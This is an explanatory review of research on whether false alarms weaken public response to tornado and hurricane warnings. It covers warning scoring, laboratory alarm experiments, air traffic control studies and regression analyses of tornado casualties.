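# Field tests of the cry-wolf effect in tornado and hurricane warnings

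## How tornado and hurricane warnings are issued and scored

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to a warning. Laboratory experiments have produced it many times, but field studies have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms also make people ignore warnings when a tornado or hurricane is on the way. The question is hard to answer partly because of how officials issue warnings and how they decide afterwards which ones were false.

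### Who warns, and how far ahead

The US National Weather Service alerts the public to tornadoes in two main steps. Its Storm Prediction Center first issues a tornado *watch* for a group of counties when the atmosphere favors tornadoes. A watch typically lasts six to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), and the center tries to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado. People under a watch need only stay alert. One of 122 local forecast offices issues a more urgent tornado *warning* when a spotter has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. The warning reaches people through sirens, television, radio and their phones. They should go at once to a storm shelter or an interior room on the lowest floor, and people in mobile homes should leave for a sturdier shelter.

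Tornado warnings give people little time to act. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. Warnings issued before the tornado came an average of 18.8 minutes ahead through 2011 and 15.6 minutes ahead from 2012 on. The Warn-on-Forecast System may give people longer notice, because it lets forecasters use computer forecasts of storms instead of waiting for radar or a spotter. With its help, forecasters alerted emergency crews in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours ahead of a strong tornado in March 2025, according to the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026).

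Hurricane warnings come much earlier than tornado warnings. The National Hurricane Center, also part of the National Weather Service, issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours, and a hurricane warning about 36 hours, before it expects winds of tropical-storm force. The power to order an evacuation belongs instead to governors, mayors or county officials, depending on the state. They often have to give the order a day or more ahead, while the forecast track can still shift a long way, because evacuating a stretch of coast takes that long. A family that evacuates pays for fuel and perhaps a motel, loses wages and may be away for days, whereas sheltering from a tornado takes about half an hour. Evacuation orders have no national score like the one for tornado warnings, so nearly everything below about scoring concerns tornadoes.

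### Four outcomes and three fractions

Officials check each tornado warning against later reports. If a tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned time, the warning was a hit. If nobody could confirm one, it was a false alarm. Including storms without warnings, there are four possible outcomes. The numbers here are for an invented county with 20 warnings.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
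|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 5 | False alarm: 15 |
| **No warning** | Missed event: 2 | All clear: 48 |

Two official measures come straight from the table:

False-alarm ratio (FAR) = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + missed events) = 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71

Three in four warnings were false, but five in seven tornadoes had a warning. A resident who sheltered about as often as warnings proved true, a habit psychologists call probability matching, would take cover for five of the 20 warnings. The invented county's rates are close to those of the country as a whole. The National Weather Service's current goals are a FAR of at most 71% and a probability of detection of at least 72%, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues,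 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general.

The false-alarm *ratio* has a near-namesake in the false-alarm *rate* of signal detection theory, the body of theory about yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. The rate has a different denominator:

False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + all clears) = 15 ÷ 63 = 0.24

Someone who hears a siren cares about the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. The false alarm rate measures the forecaster's performance as the share of harmless storms that drew a warning. A forecaster can have a low rate and a high ratio at once because harmless storms far outnumber tornadoes.

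The rate is also less certain than the ratio, because there is no natural way to count the storms that forecasters considered but did not warn about. The 48 all clears in the table are based on Brooks and Correia's assumption that tornadoes are a tenth of the events forecasters weigh. They call this value arbitrary and think the true one is unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2. At those values, the invented county's rate would be 0.11 or 0.54, while its ratio would stay at 0.75. Meteorologists also sometimes write "false alarm rate" when they mean the ratio, as Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson do in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*. Anyone comparing laboratory and field results therefore has to check which denominator each one uses.

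Hits are also hard to define. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came out after touchdown, provided the tornado was still on the ground. It now divides each tornado's time on the ground into one-minute segments and scores the share of them under warning. Bewley and colleagues describe a 16-minute tornado in the Dallas/Fort Worth area in December 2022 for which the warning came out seven minutes after touchdown. The official lead time was 2.65 minutes, although people at the start of the track had no lead time.

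### The price of fewer false alarms

A forecaster watching a rotating storm must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to issue a tornado warning. Storms that go on to produce tornadoes tend to give stronger evidence than storms that do not, but the two groups overlap. A forecaster who requires stronger evidence will therefore issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Only better radar or better science can reduce both kinds of error at once, by making the two groups easier to distinguish.

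For American forecasters, a small reduction in the false alarm ratio (FAR) would mean a larger drop in the share of tornadoes detected. The model that Brooks and Correia use implies that, with a FAR near 0.75 and the forecasting skill of 2008 to 2011, lowering the FAR by five percentage points would lower detection by about ten.

The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell to 53% by 2013 and 50% in 2016, mostly because fewer weak tornadoes were warned. The false alarm ratio (FAR) also fell, but by less, and overall skill stayed about the same. Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings in 2012, and they connect the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that hit Joplin, Missouri. Part of the drop in warned tornadoes came from shortening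 the usual warning from 45 minutes to 30.

Seven years earlier, the National Weather Service had been more willing to accept false alarms. Explaining why it was missing its false-alarm target for fiscal 2005, the agency said that higher accuracy brings a higher FAR, and that emergency managers and the media had found this "tolerable" in surveys if it came with longer lead times and better detection. Their view is not necessarily the public's. Whether the 2005 or 2012 policy was better depends heavily on the size of the cry-wolf effect. Forecasters gave up some warnings under the stricter threshold used after 2011, which may have been worthwhile if false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, but brought little benefit if they don't.

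### The national record

The national FAR changed little for decades. In *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, Sutter and Simmons (2010) credit the Doppler radars of the 1990s with lowering it from 79% to 76%, while the share of tornadoes warned for rose much more, from 35% to 60%. They put the 2004 FAR at 74.4%. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) lists 76% for fiscal 2003, 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. The target for 2004 was 70%. After missing its target twice, the agency set one of 75% for 2006, which matched the 2008 FAR as counted by Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson.

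The share of false alarms has been somewhat lower since the change of threshold. Bewley and colleagues found that the National Weather Service met its false-alarm goal in nine of the twelve fiscal years from 2011 to 2022, but kept missing its goals for detection and lead time. *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, by Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, examined the 2,010 tornado warnings issued in 2018. About 65% of the 1,722 warnings they could match to a radar signature of rotation were false. That subset leaves out warnings on the weakest rotation, so it is an imperfect guide to the whole year.

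There is no reliable national figure for 2025 or 2026. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a December summary from the research institute where Bewley and colleagues did their evaluation, still uses data from the same twelve years. The Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) defers the fiscal 2025 performance results to the fiscal 2027 budget documents.

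Bewley and colleagues found that the false alarm ratio (FAR) differed widely between forecast offices from 2017 to 2022, even between offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and could not identify the cause. Researchers can use this variation to study the cry-wolf effect by testing whether people behave differently where the actual FAR is high. The actual FAR is the ratio in the official records for one county, forecast office, television market or state.

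### From counties to polygons

Until the end of September 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties, so people could end up sheltering from a storm 30 miles away. Sutter and Simmons calculated that people spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, based on around 3,500 warnings a year, an average duration of 41 minutes and an average county population of 98,000. They valued this time at $3 billion a year, more than the property damage, injuries and deaths from tornadoes combined, though this assumes that everyone stops what they are doing for every warning.

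In October 2007 forecasters nationwide began issuing warnings for a polygon drawn around the threatened area instead of for whole counties. In tests, the polygons cut the warned area by 70 to 75 percent. Brooks and Correia found no significant break in performance at the changeover, although the official FAR might have been expected to rise. A warning now counts as a false alarm if the only tornado touches down outside the polygon, even in the same county, where it would previously have counted as a hit.

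### What one household sees

An official hit means that a tornado touched down somewhere in the warned area. For one household, that is very different from a tornado at the door. Sutter and Simmons supply the numbers for a rough calculation. The typical county struck by a tornado covers about 1,000 square miles, and the average tornado damages about 0.3 square miles. With a FAR of 0.74:

Chance that a warned county has a tornado = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

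Chance that the tornado damages a given home = 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0003

Chance that a warning means damage at that home = 0.26 × 0.0003 = 0.000078, or about 1 in 13,000

A polygon 70 to 75 percent smaller than the county covers 250 to 300 square miles. If the false alarm ratio (FAR) stays the same, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,500, with a range of 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 3,200.

This estimate is crude because it assumes that tornadoes are spread evenly over the county and that each verified warning has one tornado, and it uses an average damage area that a few very large tornadoes probably inflate. But no reasonable correction would eliminate the difference between the official record, in which one warning in four comes true, and an individual's own record, in which one in several thousand does.

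A household that gets three county warnings a year for 70 years would get 210 in total, and officials would score about 155 of them as false alarms and 55 as hits. The chance that the house is never damaged during any of these warnings is more than 98%. Issuing warnings for polygons instead of whole counties would spare the household most of the warnings but would not change the danger to the house.

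Even if the FAR were zero, so that every county warning came with a tornado, a given home would be damaged only once in about 3,300 warnings. Shrinking the warned area in 2007 reduced the number of warnings a home received for each time it was damaged by roughly as much as eliminating every false alarm would have.

If people judge a warning by whether their own home was damaged, even a "true" warning looks false to nearly everyone who receives it. This complicates any study that compares places by their actual false alarm ratio (FAR). Residents of a county with a FAR of 0.65 have had almost the same direct experience as residents of a county with a FAR of 0.80. In both counties, the siren sounded and their house was fine. They can notice the difference only if they see the funnel cloud, hear about damage elsewhere in the county, or know someone whose home was damaged. How much they notice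 depends on what they count as a false alarm, which researchers have had to find out by asking them.

### Close calls

Some of the trouble comes from having only two grades for a warning. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Lindsey Barnes and colleagues (2007) proposed a third, the close call, for warnings that were nearly right. They argued that a warning that misses by two minutes should not get the same grade as one that misses by two hours. Their fuller scheme sorts events into unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned and falsely warned, according to the size of the error in place, time and intensity.

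A separate category for close calls would include many warnings that are officially scored as false alarms. Hannah Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson collected 13,593 official false alarms from 2000 to 2004. Only 31.6% were issued on days when the forecast office confirmed no tornadoes in its area. The rest came on days with at least one confirmed tornado. But a forecast office covers many counties, so many of those tornadoes must have been too far from the warned county to count as close calls. Some other official false alarms were probably correct warnings, because weak tornadoes in sparsely populated areas often go unconfirmed.

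Two days in their data show how much the weather behind false alarms can differ, though the official false alarm ratio counts them all the same. On February 18, 2000, the Nashville office issued 40 tornado warnings in about four hours as a line of storms crossed central Tennessee, and no one there reported a tornado, large hail or even high winds. On September 15, 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached the Gulf Coast, the Tallahassee office issued 70 warnings that turned out to be false alarms, but 18 tornadoes did touch down in its area that day.

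## The laboratory findings that the field studies test

In a laboratory, psychologists can give some people many false alarms and others few, and count how often each person responds. Most of their experiments found that false alarms make people respond less often, but the size of the drop varies widely, and so does the effect that field researchers should expect.

### A cancelled threat

In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa who specialized in stress, threatened volunteers with a painful shock and then cancelled it. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Each false alarm made the volunteers believe the warnings less, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

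When a threatened shock is cancelled, the volunteer knows at once that the alarm was false. A tornado warning expires without anyone telling the household whether a tornado touched down eight miles away.

### Matching the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms when different shares of them are true. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding mental and manual task and interrupted it with alarms that combined a colored light and a cockpit sound. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, a false-alarm ratio (FAR) of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. About 90% of the students matched probabilities, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true, half when half were true, and so on. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*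 (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on an experiment with the same number of students, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Someone who answers a random quarter of them will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores them all will be right 75% of the time. If ignoring a true alarm costs more than answering a false one, the best policy is still all or nothing:

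Respond to every alarm if: chance that it is true > cost of responding ÷ loss avoided by responding

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that many people behave this way. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones in every condition. The experimenters varied only how common faults were, so that the alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

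Average response rates resembled matching when half the alarms or fewer were true. They rose from about 16% for the least reliable alarm to nearly 100% for the two most reliable. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, three answered practically all of them, and only 16 fell in between. Those in between tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict, as Bliss's students had.

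A town where 30% of people take shelter could therefore contain many people who shelter occasionally, or a minority who always shelter and a majority who never do. A field survey about a single warning could not distinguish between these two cases.

In another 1995 experiment, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were, according to a summary by Manzey and colleagues. American tornado warnings have been true about 25% to 35% of the time, which suggests that people may respond to them slowly.

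### Salting the roads

The laboratory study closest to a weather warning is LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast low temperature and chose between salting the roads for $1,000 and risking a $5,000 penalty if it froze. Most also got advice from a computerized aid, and some of those students also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn analyzed data from 354 students, after excluding outliers and people who salted every night. Jared LeClerc had described the experiment in more detail in his 2014 dissertation at the University of Washington.

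They varied the false alarms as a forecaster would, by moving the threshold for a warning. The aid advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. With these costs, 20 percent was the best threshold. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The table gives figures from LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, and the number of missed freezes calculated from them. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the decisions of students with the aid matched its advice no more often than those of students who never saw it.

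| Threshold | Times aid advised salting | False alarms | FAR | Missed freezes | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0.68 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

The top two rows show the cry-wolf effect. Students who received nine more false alarms followed the advice about half a standard deviation less, and also trusted it less. In their paper, quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. But the aid with the 10% threshold advised salting on 56 of 60 nights, and students may have ignored it partly because advice that hardly ever changes is of little use, regardless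 of how often it is right.

Further down the table, however, lowering the FAR from 0.64 to 0.60 made no detectable difference to compliance, trust or decision quality among students who saw no probabilities. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. With the threshold at 20%, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the FAR fell by only four percentage points.

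Trust and behavior also diverged. Students gave a slightly higher average trust rating to the aid with the 40% threshold, which had the fewest false alarms, than to any other. That aid also missed 11 of 18 freezes, and anyone who followed it exactly would have finished with no money. A survey that finds more trust where false alarms are rare therefore doesn't establish that people there respond more.

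### Ten seasons of warnings

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a much larger online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons. In each season, they held 500 points, worth £5, and saw a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, which came with a warning if the probability was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. Participants without protection would lose all 500 points if the season was extreme.

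For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts and a second group received forecasts that exaggerated the danger. False alarms occurred in 13% of seasons for the accurate group and 48% for the second group. The share of warnings that were false (FAR) was 0.25 for the accurate group and 0.58 for the second. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among those who received a warning, the accurate group offered 330 points on average and the false-alarm group offered 305.

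There was a small cry-wolf effect. More than doubling the FAR cut the average offer by about 8%. False alarms in the first three seasons mattered about as much as those in the last three, so the effect did not fade, at least over ten rounds that took about ten minutes. The stated probability generally had a stronger influence than the history of false alarms, and when it rose, participants in the false-alarm group raised their offers about as much as the accurate group did.

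A third group had forecasts that understated the danger, and 47% of its seasons were missed events. Each person received only one or two warnings over nine seasons, so although just 13% of seasons had false alarms, these made up about four-fifths of the group's warnings. This was by far the highest FAR of the three groups, yet the group responded most strongly, offering 349 points after a warning. Its members had seen few false alarms and many disasters that came without warning, and that history evidently influenced them more than the ratio did. The same could be true of a county with few warnings, where a high FAR may come from three or four false alarms that hardly anyone remembers.

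Missed events also explain why later authors cite the road-salting experiment both for and against the cry-wolf effect. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite it as evidence of the effect, but also for the finding that compliance fell when false alarms became rarer and misses more common. These two results are at opposite ends of the table above. They regard their own third group as contradicting the second finding, since misses made its members respond more to warnings. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because LeClerc's score counts obedience to "don't salt" as well as to "salt". A student who began salting against the aid's advice after several missed freezes would lower the score by being more cautious.

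### What the field should show

If the laboratory results carry over to tornadoes and hurricanes, people should take protective action less often where the FAR is higher. How much less depends on which experiment is the better guide. Under strict probability matching:

Share of warnings that people act on = 1 − FAR

If people acted on the same share of warnings as proved correct, they would act on 35% in a county with a FAR of 0.65 and 20% in a county with a FAR of 0.80. That is a relative drop of more than 40%, which an ordinary survey could detect. If the response instead fell at the same rate as the offers in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, the same gap in FAR would reduce it by only 3 or 4%. Most surveys would miss a drop that small, so a study that found "no effect" would be compatible with a small one.

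People who follow the all-or-nothing rule would respond differently. Each would shelter only while the FAR stayed below some threshold, which depends on how much trouble sheltering is and how much harm it might prevent. A change in the FAR would affect only those whose threshold it crossed. A parent who can just walk down to the basement might shelter at any FAR a forecast office has recorded. Someone in a mobile home who has to drive to a shelter at two in the morning might stop at a much lower FAR. The share of a county's residents who shelter would still fall as the FAR rose, but perhaps unevenly.

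The actual FAR can change behavior only through the perceived FAR, a person's own estimate of how often warnings are false. If residents of the two counties hold the same belief about their warnings, they should respond alike, even if the cry-wolf effect is strong in each individual. Researchers who compare actual FARs are therefore testing both whether people detect the difference and whether they act on it.

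### Why false alarms are easy to notice in a laboratory

Experimenters try to make sure that people detect the difference in reliability. Manzey and colleagues gave each student 100 practice alarms and non-alarms, and sounded a buzzer after every wrong decision. By the end, the students' estimates of the alarm's reliability were mostly close to the truth, and the experimenters then told them the exact figures. LeClerc's students went through 60 simulated nights in one sitting. A household that receives three tornado warnings a year would need 20 years to get 60, and would have forgotten most of them.

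Participants in these experiments also find out quickly and with certainty whether it froze. Residents seldom get such a clear answer after a tornado warning.

Laboratory alarms also usually come from a single source, so participants know where each one came from. Outside the laboratory, people receive many kinds of warnings through sirens, television and phones. According to Nautilus, American authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts to phones in the system's first decade, for missing children as well as storms. A resident may blame the weather service for an alert it did not send.

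Small stakes help as well, because participants can ignore an alarm to see what happens without losing much. The best-paid of Manzey's students earned a bonus of €8, and a wrong decision lost them a couple of points. Few people would ignore a tornado siren just to see what happens. Higher stakes also change the sensible response, since under the all-or-nothing rule a large enough potential loss justifies acting on alarms that are nearly always false.

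Most of these experiments also exaggerate the problem because participants could not check alarms for themselves, as people under a tornado warning can by looking outside. When Manzey and colleagues let students check an alarm against other data before responding, the students ignored far fewer alarms, although a heavier workload changed this result.

Occasionally a real place comes close to laboratory conditions. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam with its own warning siren. In July 2020 the siren sounded by mistake, and the road out of town filled with cars. Seven more false alarms followed over about four years. Everyone knew which siren it was and soon learned that the dam had held. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody else came. His account is roughly what Breznitz would have predicted, but it is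 one man's recollection, and the local senior center says that the false alarms left it better prepared.

### Air traffic controllers

An early check outside the laboratory came from air traffic controllers, whose computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts at American centers handling aircraft between airports were unnecessary.

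Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records from five en-route air traffic control facilities. They used the aircraft tracks around 497 alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long the controller took to respond. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft did not come too close together more often. In many cases the controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

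Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their result does fit Manzey's finding about checking, because controllers can see the aircraft on a screen and judge for themselves whether an alert is right. Controllers also have training and a professional duty to respond. A family sheltering in a hallway at night has no radar and no such duty, so the study is better evidence that false alarms *can* be harmless than that they are harmless to the public.

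Even controllers do not always tolerate false alarms. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a system in West Africa where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Most of the false alerts occurred because the computer had mistaken one aircraft for two. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they still analyzed each alert before acknowledging it, while the other seven simply suppressed the alerts.

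## Casualty records: are tornadoes deadlier where false alarms are common?

If false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings, tornadoes should kill and injure more people where false alarms have been common. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using official records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found a large effect, although earlier field research had found little evidence of one. They explained their method more fully a year later in the book chapter that also estimated the monetary value of the time people spend under warnings.

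### Giving each tornado a false-alarm ratio

Simmons and Sutter wanted to count only past warnings that could have influenced the people in a tornado's path, so they used recent warnings from the surrounding area. A single national ratio would have let them compare only earlier years with later ones, and many other things changed over those years. In the 2010 chapter, they used warnings from the tornado's state over the previous 12 months. For a tornado that struck Alabama in April 2000, the ratio would be the share of Alabama's tornado warnings since April 1999 that had been false. For the 2009 paper, they also calculated one-year and two-year ratios for the areas served by forecast offices and for television markets, the groups of counties that the ratings company Nielsen assigns to the same local stations.

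Each of these ratios covers more than one county. A resident of El Paso has no experience of warnings in Houston, more than 600 miles away, but both cities' warnings count toward the ratio for Texas. Ratios for television markets are probably closer to what people experience, because local stations report warnings throughout the market.

The next step was to estimate how casualties varied with the ratio when other things were equal. About 98% of tornadoes kill nobody, so the number of deaths is nearly always zero and occasionally large, and ordinary regression handles such counts badly. Sutter and Simmons used a Poisson regression, which suits counts, for deaths. For injuries they used a negative binomial regression, which allows for even more uneven counts. Both have the same basic form:

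ln(expected casualties) = b × FAR + effects of all the other variables

If the coefficient *b* is positive, expected casualties rise by a fixed percentage for each step up in the false-alarm ratio (FAR).

The other variables in the 2010 version include the tornado's path length and its strength on the Fujita scale, which runs from F0 for light damage to F5 for houses swept off their foundations. They also include the hour, month and year, whether it was a weekend, and how many minutes of warning people had. For the counties in the path, Sutter and Simmons added population density, the share of homes that are mobile homes, income, poverty, education, age, sex, race, commuting times and the rural share of the population.

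Several of these affect the death toll far more than false alarms could. An F5 tornado causes about 27,000 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar F0. A tornado after midnight kills nearly two and a half times as many people as one in the early afternoon, and a February tornado kills more than 14 times as many as a July one. A small error in how the regression handles any of these could therefore outweigh a modest cry-wolf effect.

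### Four or five lives a year

In the 2009 paper, Simmons and Sutter found that an increase of one standard deviation in the FAR, a typical difference from the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The size of the effect depended on the area and period they used to calculate the ratio, but they found it in every version. They estimated that the fall in the national FAR over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

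Sutter and Simmons reported lower estimates in their 2010 chapter. An increase of one standard deviation (0.117) in the state false-alarm ratio went with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. The estimates may be lower because they included more information about the counties than in some of their earlier work.

Their coefficient for deaths was 0.784, which makes it possible to estimate how many lives a lower FAR would save:

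Effect of a FAR 0.117 higher = e^(0.784 × 0.117) − 1 = 9.6% more deaths

Effect of a FAR 0.10 lower = 1 − e^(−0.784 × 0.10) = 7.5% fewer deaths

The rounded figure of 10% implies a coefficient of about 0.81 and a reduction of nearly 8%. Tornadoes killed an average of 58.6 Americans a year from 1996 to 2006, so a national FAR of 0.64 instead of 0.74 would have saved four or five lives a year and prevented about 68 of the 999 injuries.

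The number of lives saved is very uncertain. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.353, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.48. The lower FAR would save one life every two years at the bottom of that range and eight a year at the top.

### Compared with the laboratory

Strict probability matching would have a larger effect than the one in the 2010 chapter. Suppose the FAR rises by about one standard deviation, from 0.74 to 0.86, and people act on the same share of warnings as prove true. The response would fall from 26% to 14%, or by nearly half. Sutter and Simmons found that warnings 11 to 15 minutes ahead of a tornado reduced deaths by 31%, compared with no warning, and warnings 6 to 10 minutes ahead reduced them by 51%. If the benefit of a warning is proportional to the share of people who respond:

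Deaths after the rise ÷ deaths before = (1 − benefit × 14 ÷ 26) ÷ (1 − benefit)

With a benefit of 31%: 0.833 ÷ 0.69 = 1.21

With a benefit of 51%: 0.725 ÷ 0.49 = 1.48

Deaths would rise by 21% to 48%. These figures are only an illustration, since they assume that every tornado comes with a warning of this length, that residents know the official ratio and match it exactly, and that sheltering is equally effective for everyone who does it.

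The 10% rise in deaths in the 2010 chapter is less than half the smallest of these increases, although the 12% to 29% in the 2009 paper overlaps with them. For deaths to rise by 10%, the response would have to fall by between a tenth and just over a fifth. In a town where half the residents usually take shelter, that would mean 39% to 45% doing so after the FAR rose. The much weaker effect in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' online experiment would reduce the response by about 3% and raise deaths by 1% to 3%.

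The casualty estimates therefore fall between the two laboratory predictions. They are large for an effect that depends on people noticing whether 74% or 86% of a whole state's warnings were false.

### A few dozen disasters

Only 347 of the almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and the 41 that killed five or more people caused half of all the deaths, so the result for deaths could depend heavily on where a few dozen tornadoes struck. Tornadoes that hit the same state on the same day share almost the same FAR, so they are not independent tests. Sutter and Simmons describe no adjustment for this.

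Another of their results shows how badly a few disasters can distort an estimate. Warnings issued 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57% more deaths than no warning, and those issued 21 to 30 minutes ahead with 49% more. The 57% estimate is 3.4 standard errors from zero, so by that measure it is better supported than the false-alarm effect on deaths, which is 2.2 standard errors from zero.

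Sutter and Simmons suspect that this result is an anomaly caused by a handful of very deadly tornadoes that happened to have early warnings. In 1987, for example, a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after the warning came out. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast the warning. A few such disasters could also make false alarms look deadlier than they are.

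Injuries are better evidence because there are many more of them. In the data, 1,988 tornadoes injured at least one person, and the false-alarm coefficient for injuries is 2.7 standard errors from zero. Warnings were also associated with fewer injuries at every lead time, so the strange result for early warnings does not appear here.

Simmons and Sutter inferred a weaker response from the higher casualties, without observing whether anyone took shelter. Later studies asked residents what they did. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action.

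The casualty records could provide a sharper test if tornadoes with and without warnings were compared. Simmons and Sutter (2011) report in *Tornado Warnings* that 69% of tornadoes in 2004 had a warning. Past false alarms can't weaken people's response to a warning that never came, so a cry-wolf effect should appear among warned tornadoes and be absent, or nearly absent, among unwarned ones. If unwarned tornadoes were also deadlier where the FAR was high, something else about those places would have to be responsible. The 2010 regression uses a single false-alarm term for all tornadoes, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

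### What else differs where false alarms are common

False alarms are most common when tornadoes are most dangerous. According to an abstract posted in the weather-forum thread *Tornado warning false alarms and the optimum warning lead time*, Brotzge and colleagues (2011) analyzed all American tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004 and found that the FAR was highest outside the main storm periods, including at night and in winter. A simple comparison would therefore link false alarms with deaths even if nobody ignored a warning. Simmons and Sutter's regression mostly avoids this problem by comparing tornadoes that struck at similar hours and in the same month.

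Housing is harder to control for. Mobile homes were 7.6% of American housing in 2000, but 43% of tornado deaths from 1985 to 2007 happened in them. The regression accounts for how many mobile homes a county has, but not how well they are built. After tornadoes killed 21 people in manufactured homes in Lake County, Florida, in February 2007, Simmons and Sutter found that homes built to newer wind standards were 79% less likely to be leveled than older ones. If states with many false alarms also have older mobile homes, their tornadoes will kill more people for reasons unrelated to warnings.

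Differences in television coverage could also distort the result. Simmons and Sutter (2012), in *Broadcast Meteorology and Tornado Fatalities*, found that casualties differ systematically between television markets, and that fewer people die in markets whose stations put more resources into weather. The regression in the 2010 chapter has no controls for local stations. If areas with many false alarms tend to have thinner weather coverage, the regression would attribute to false alarms deaths that better coverage might have prevented.

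Radar could bias the result in either direction. Brotzge and colleagues found markedly fewer false alarms more than 150 km from a radar, apparently because forecasters issue fewer warnings overall there. People in those areas get few false alarms but poor protection, which would tend to hide a cry-wolf effect. But the Doppler radars introduced in the 1990s reduced both false alarms and casualties. Sutter and Simmons put the arrival of the new radars and the details of warnings in separate regressions, so their estimate of the benefit of fewer false alarms could include some of the benefit of better radar. Their controls for each year would remove only part of that bias, because the radars arrived at different offices in different years.

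Even the size of counties matters, because warnings covered whole counties until October 2007. A tornado is less likely to touch down inside a small county, and Brotzge and colleagues found a FAR of about 80% in counties of less than 1,000 square kilometers, or 386 square miles. But a warning for a small county is also more specific. Using the same rough method as for the typical county earlier:

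Chance of damage to a given home = 0.20 × 0.3 ÷ 386 = 0.000155, or about 1 in 6,400

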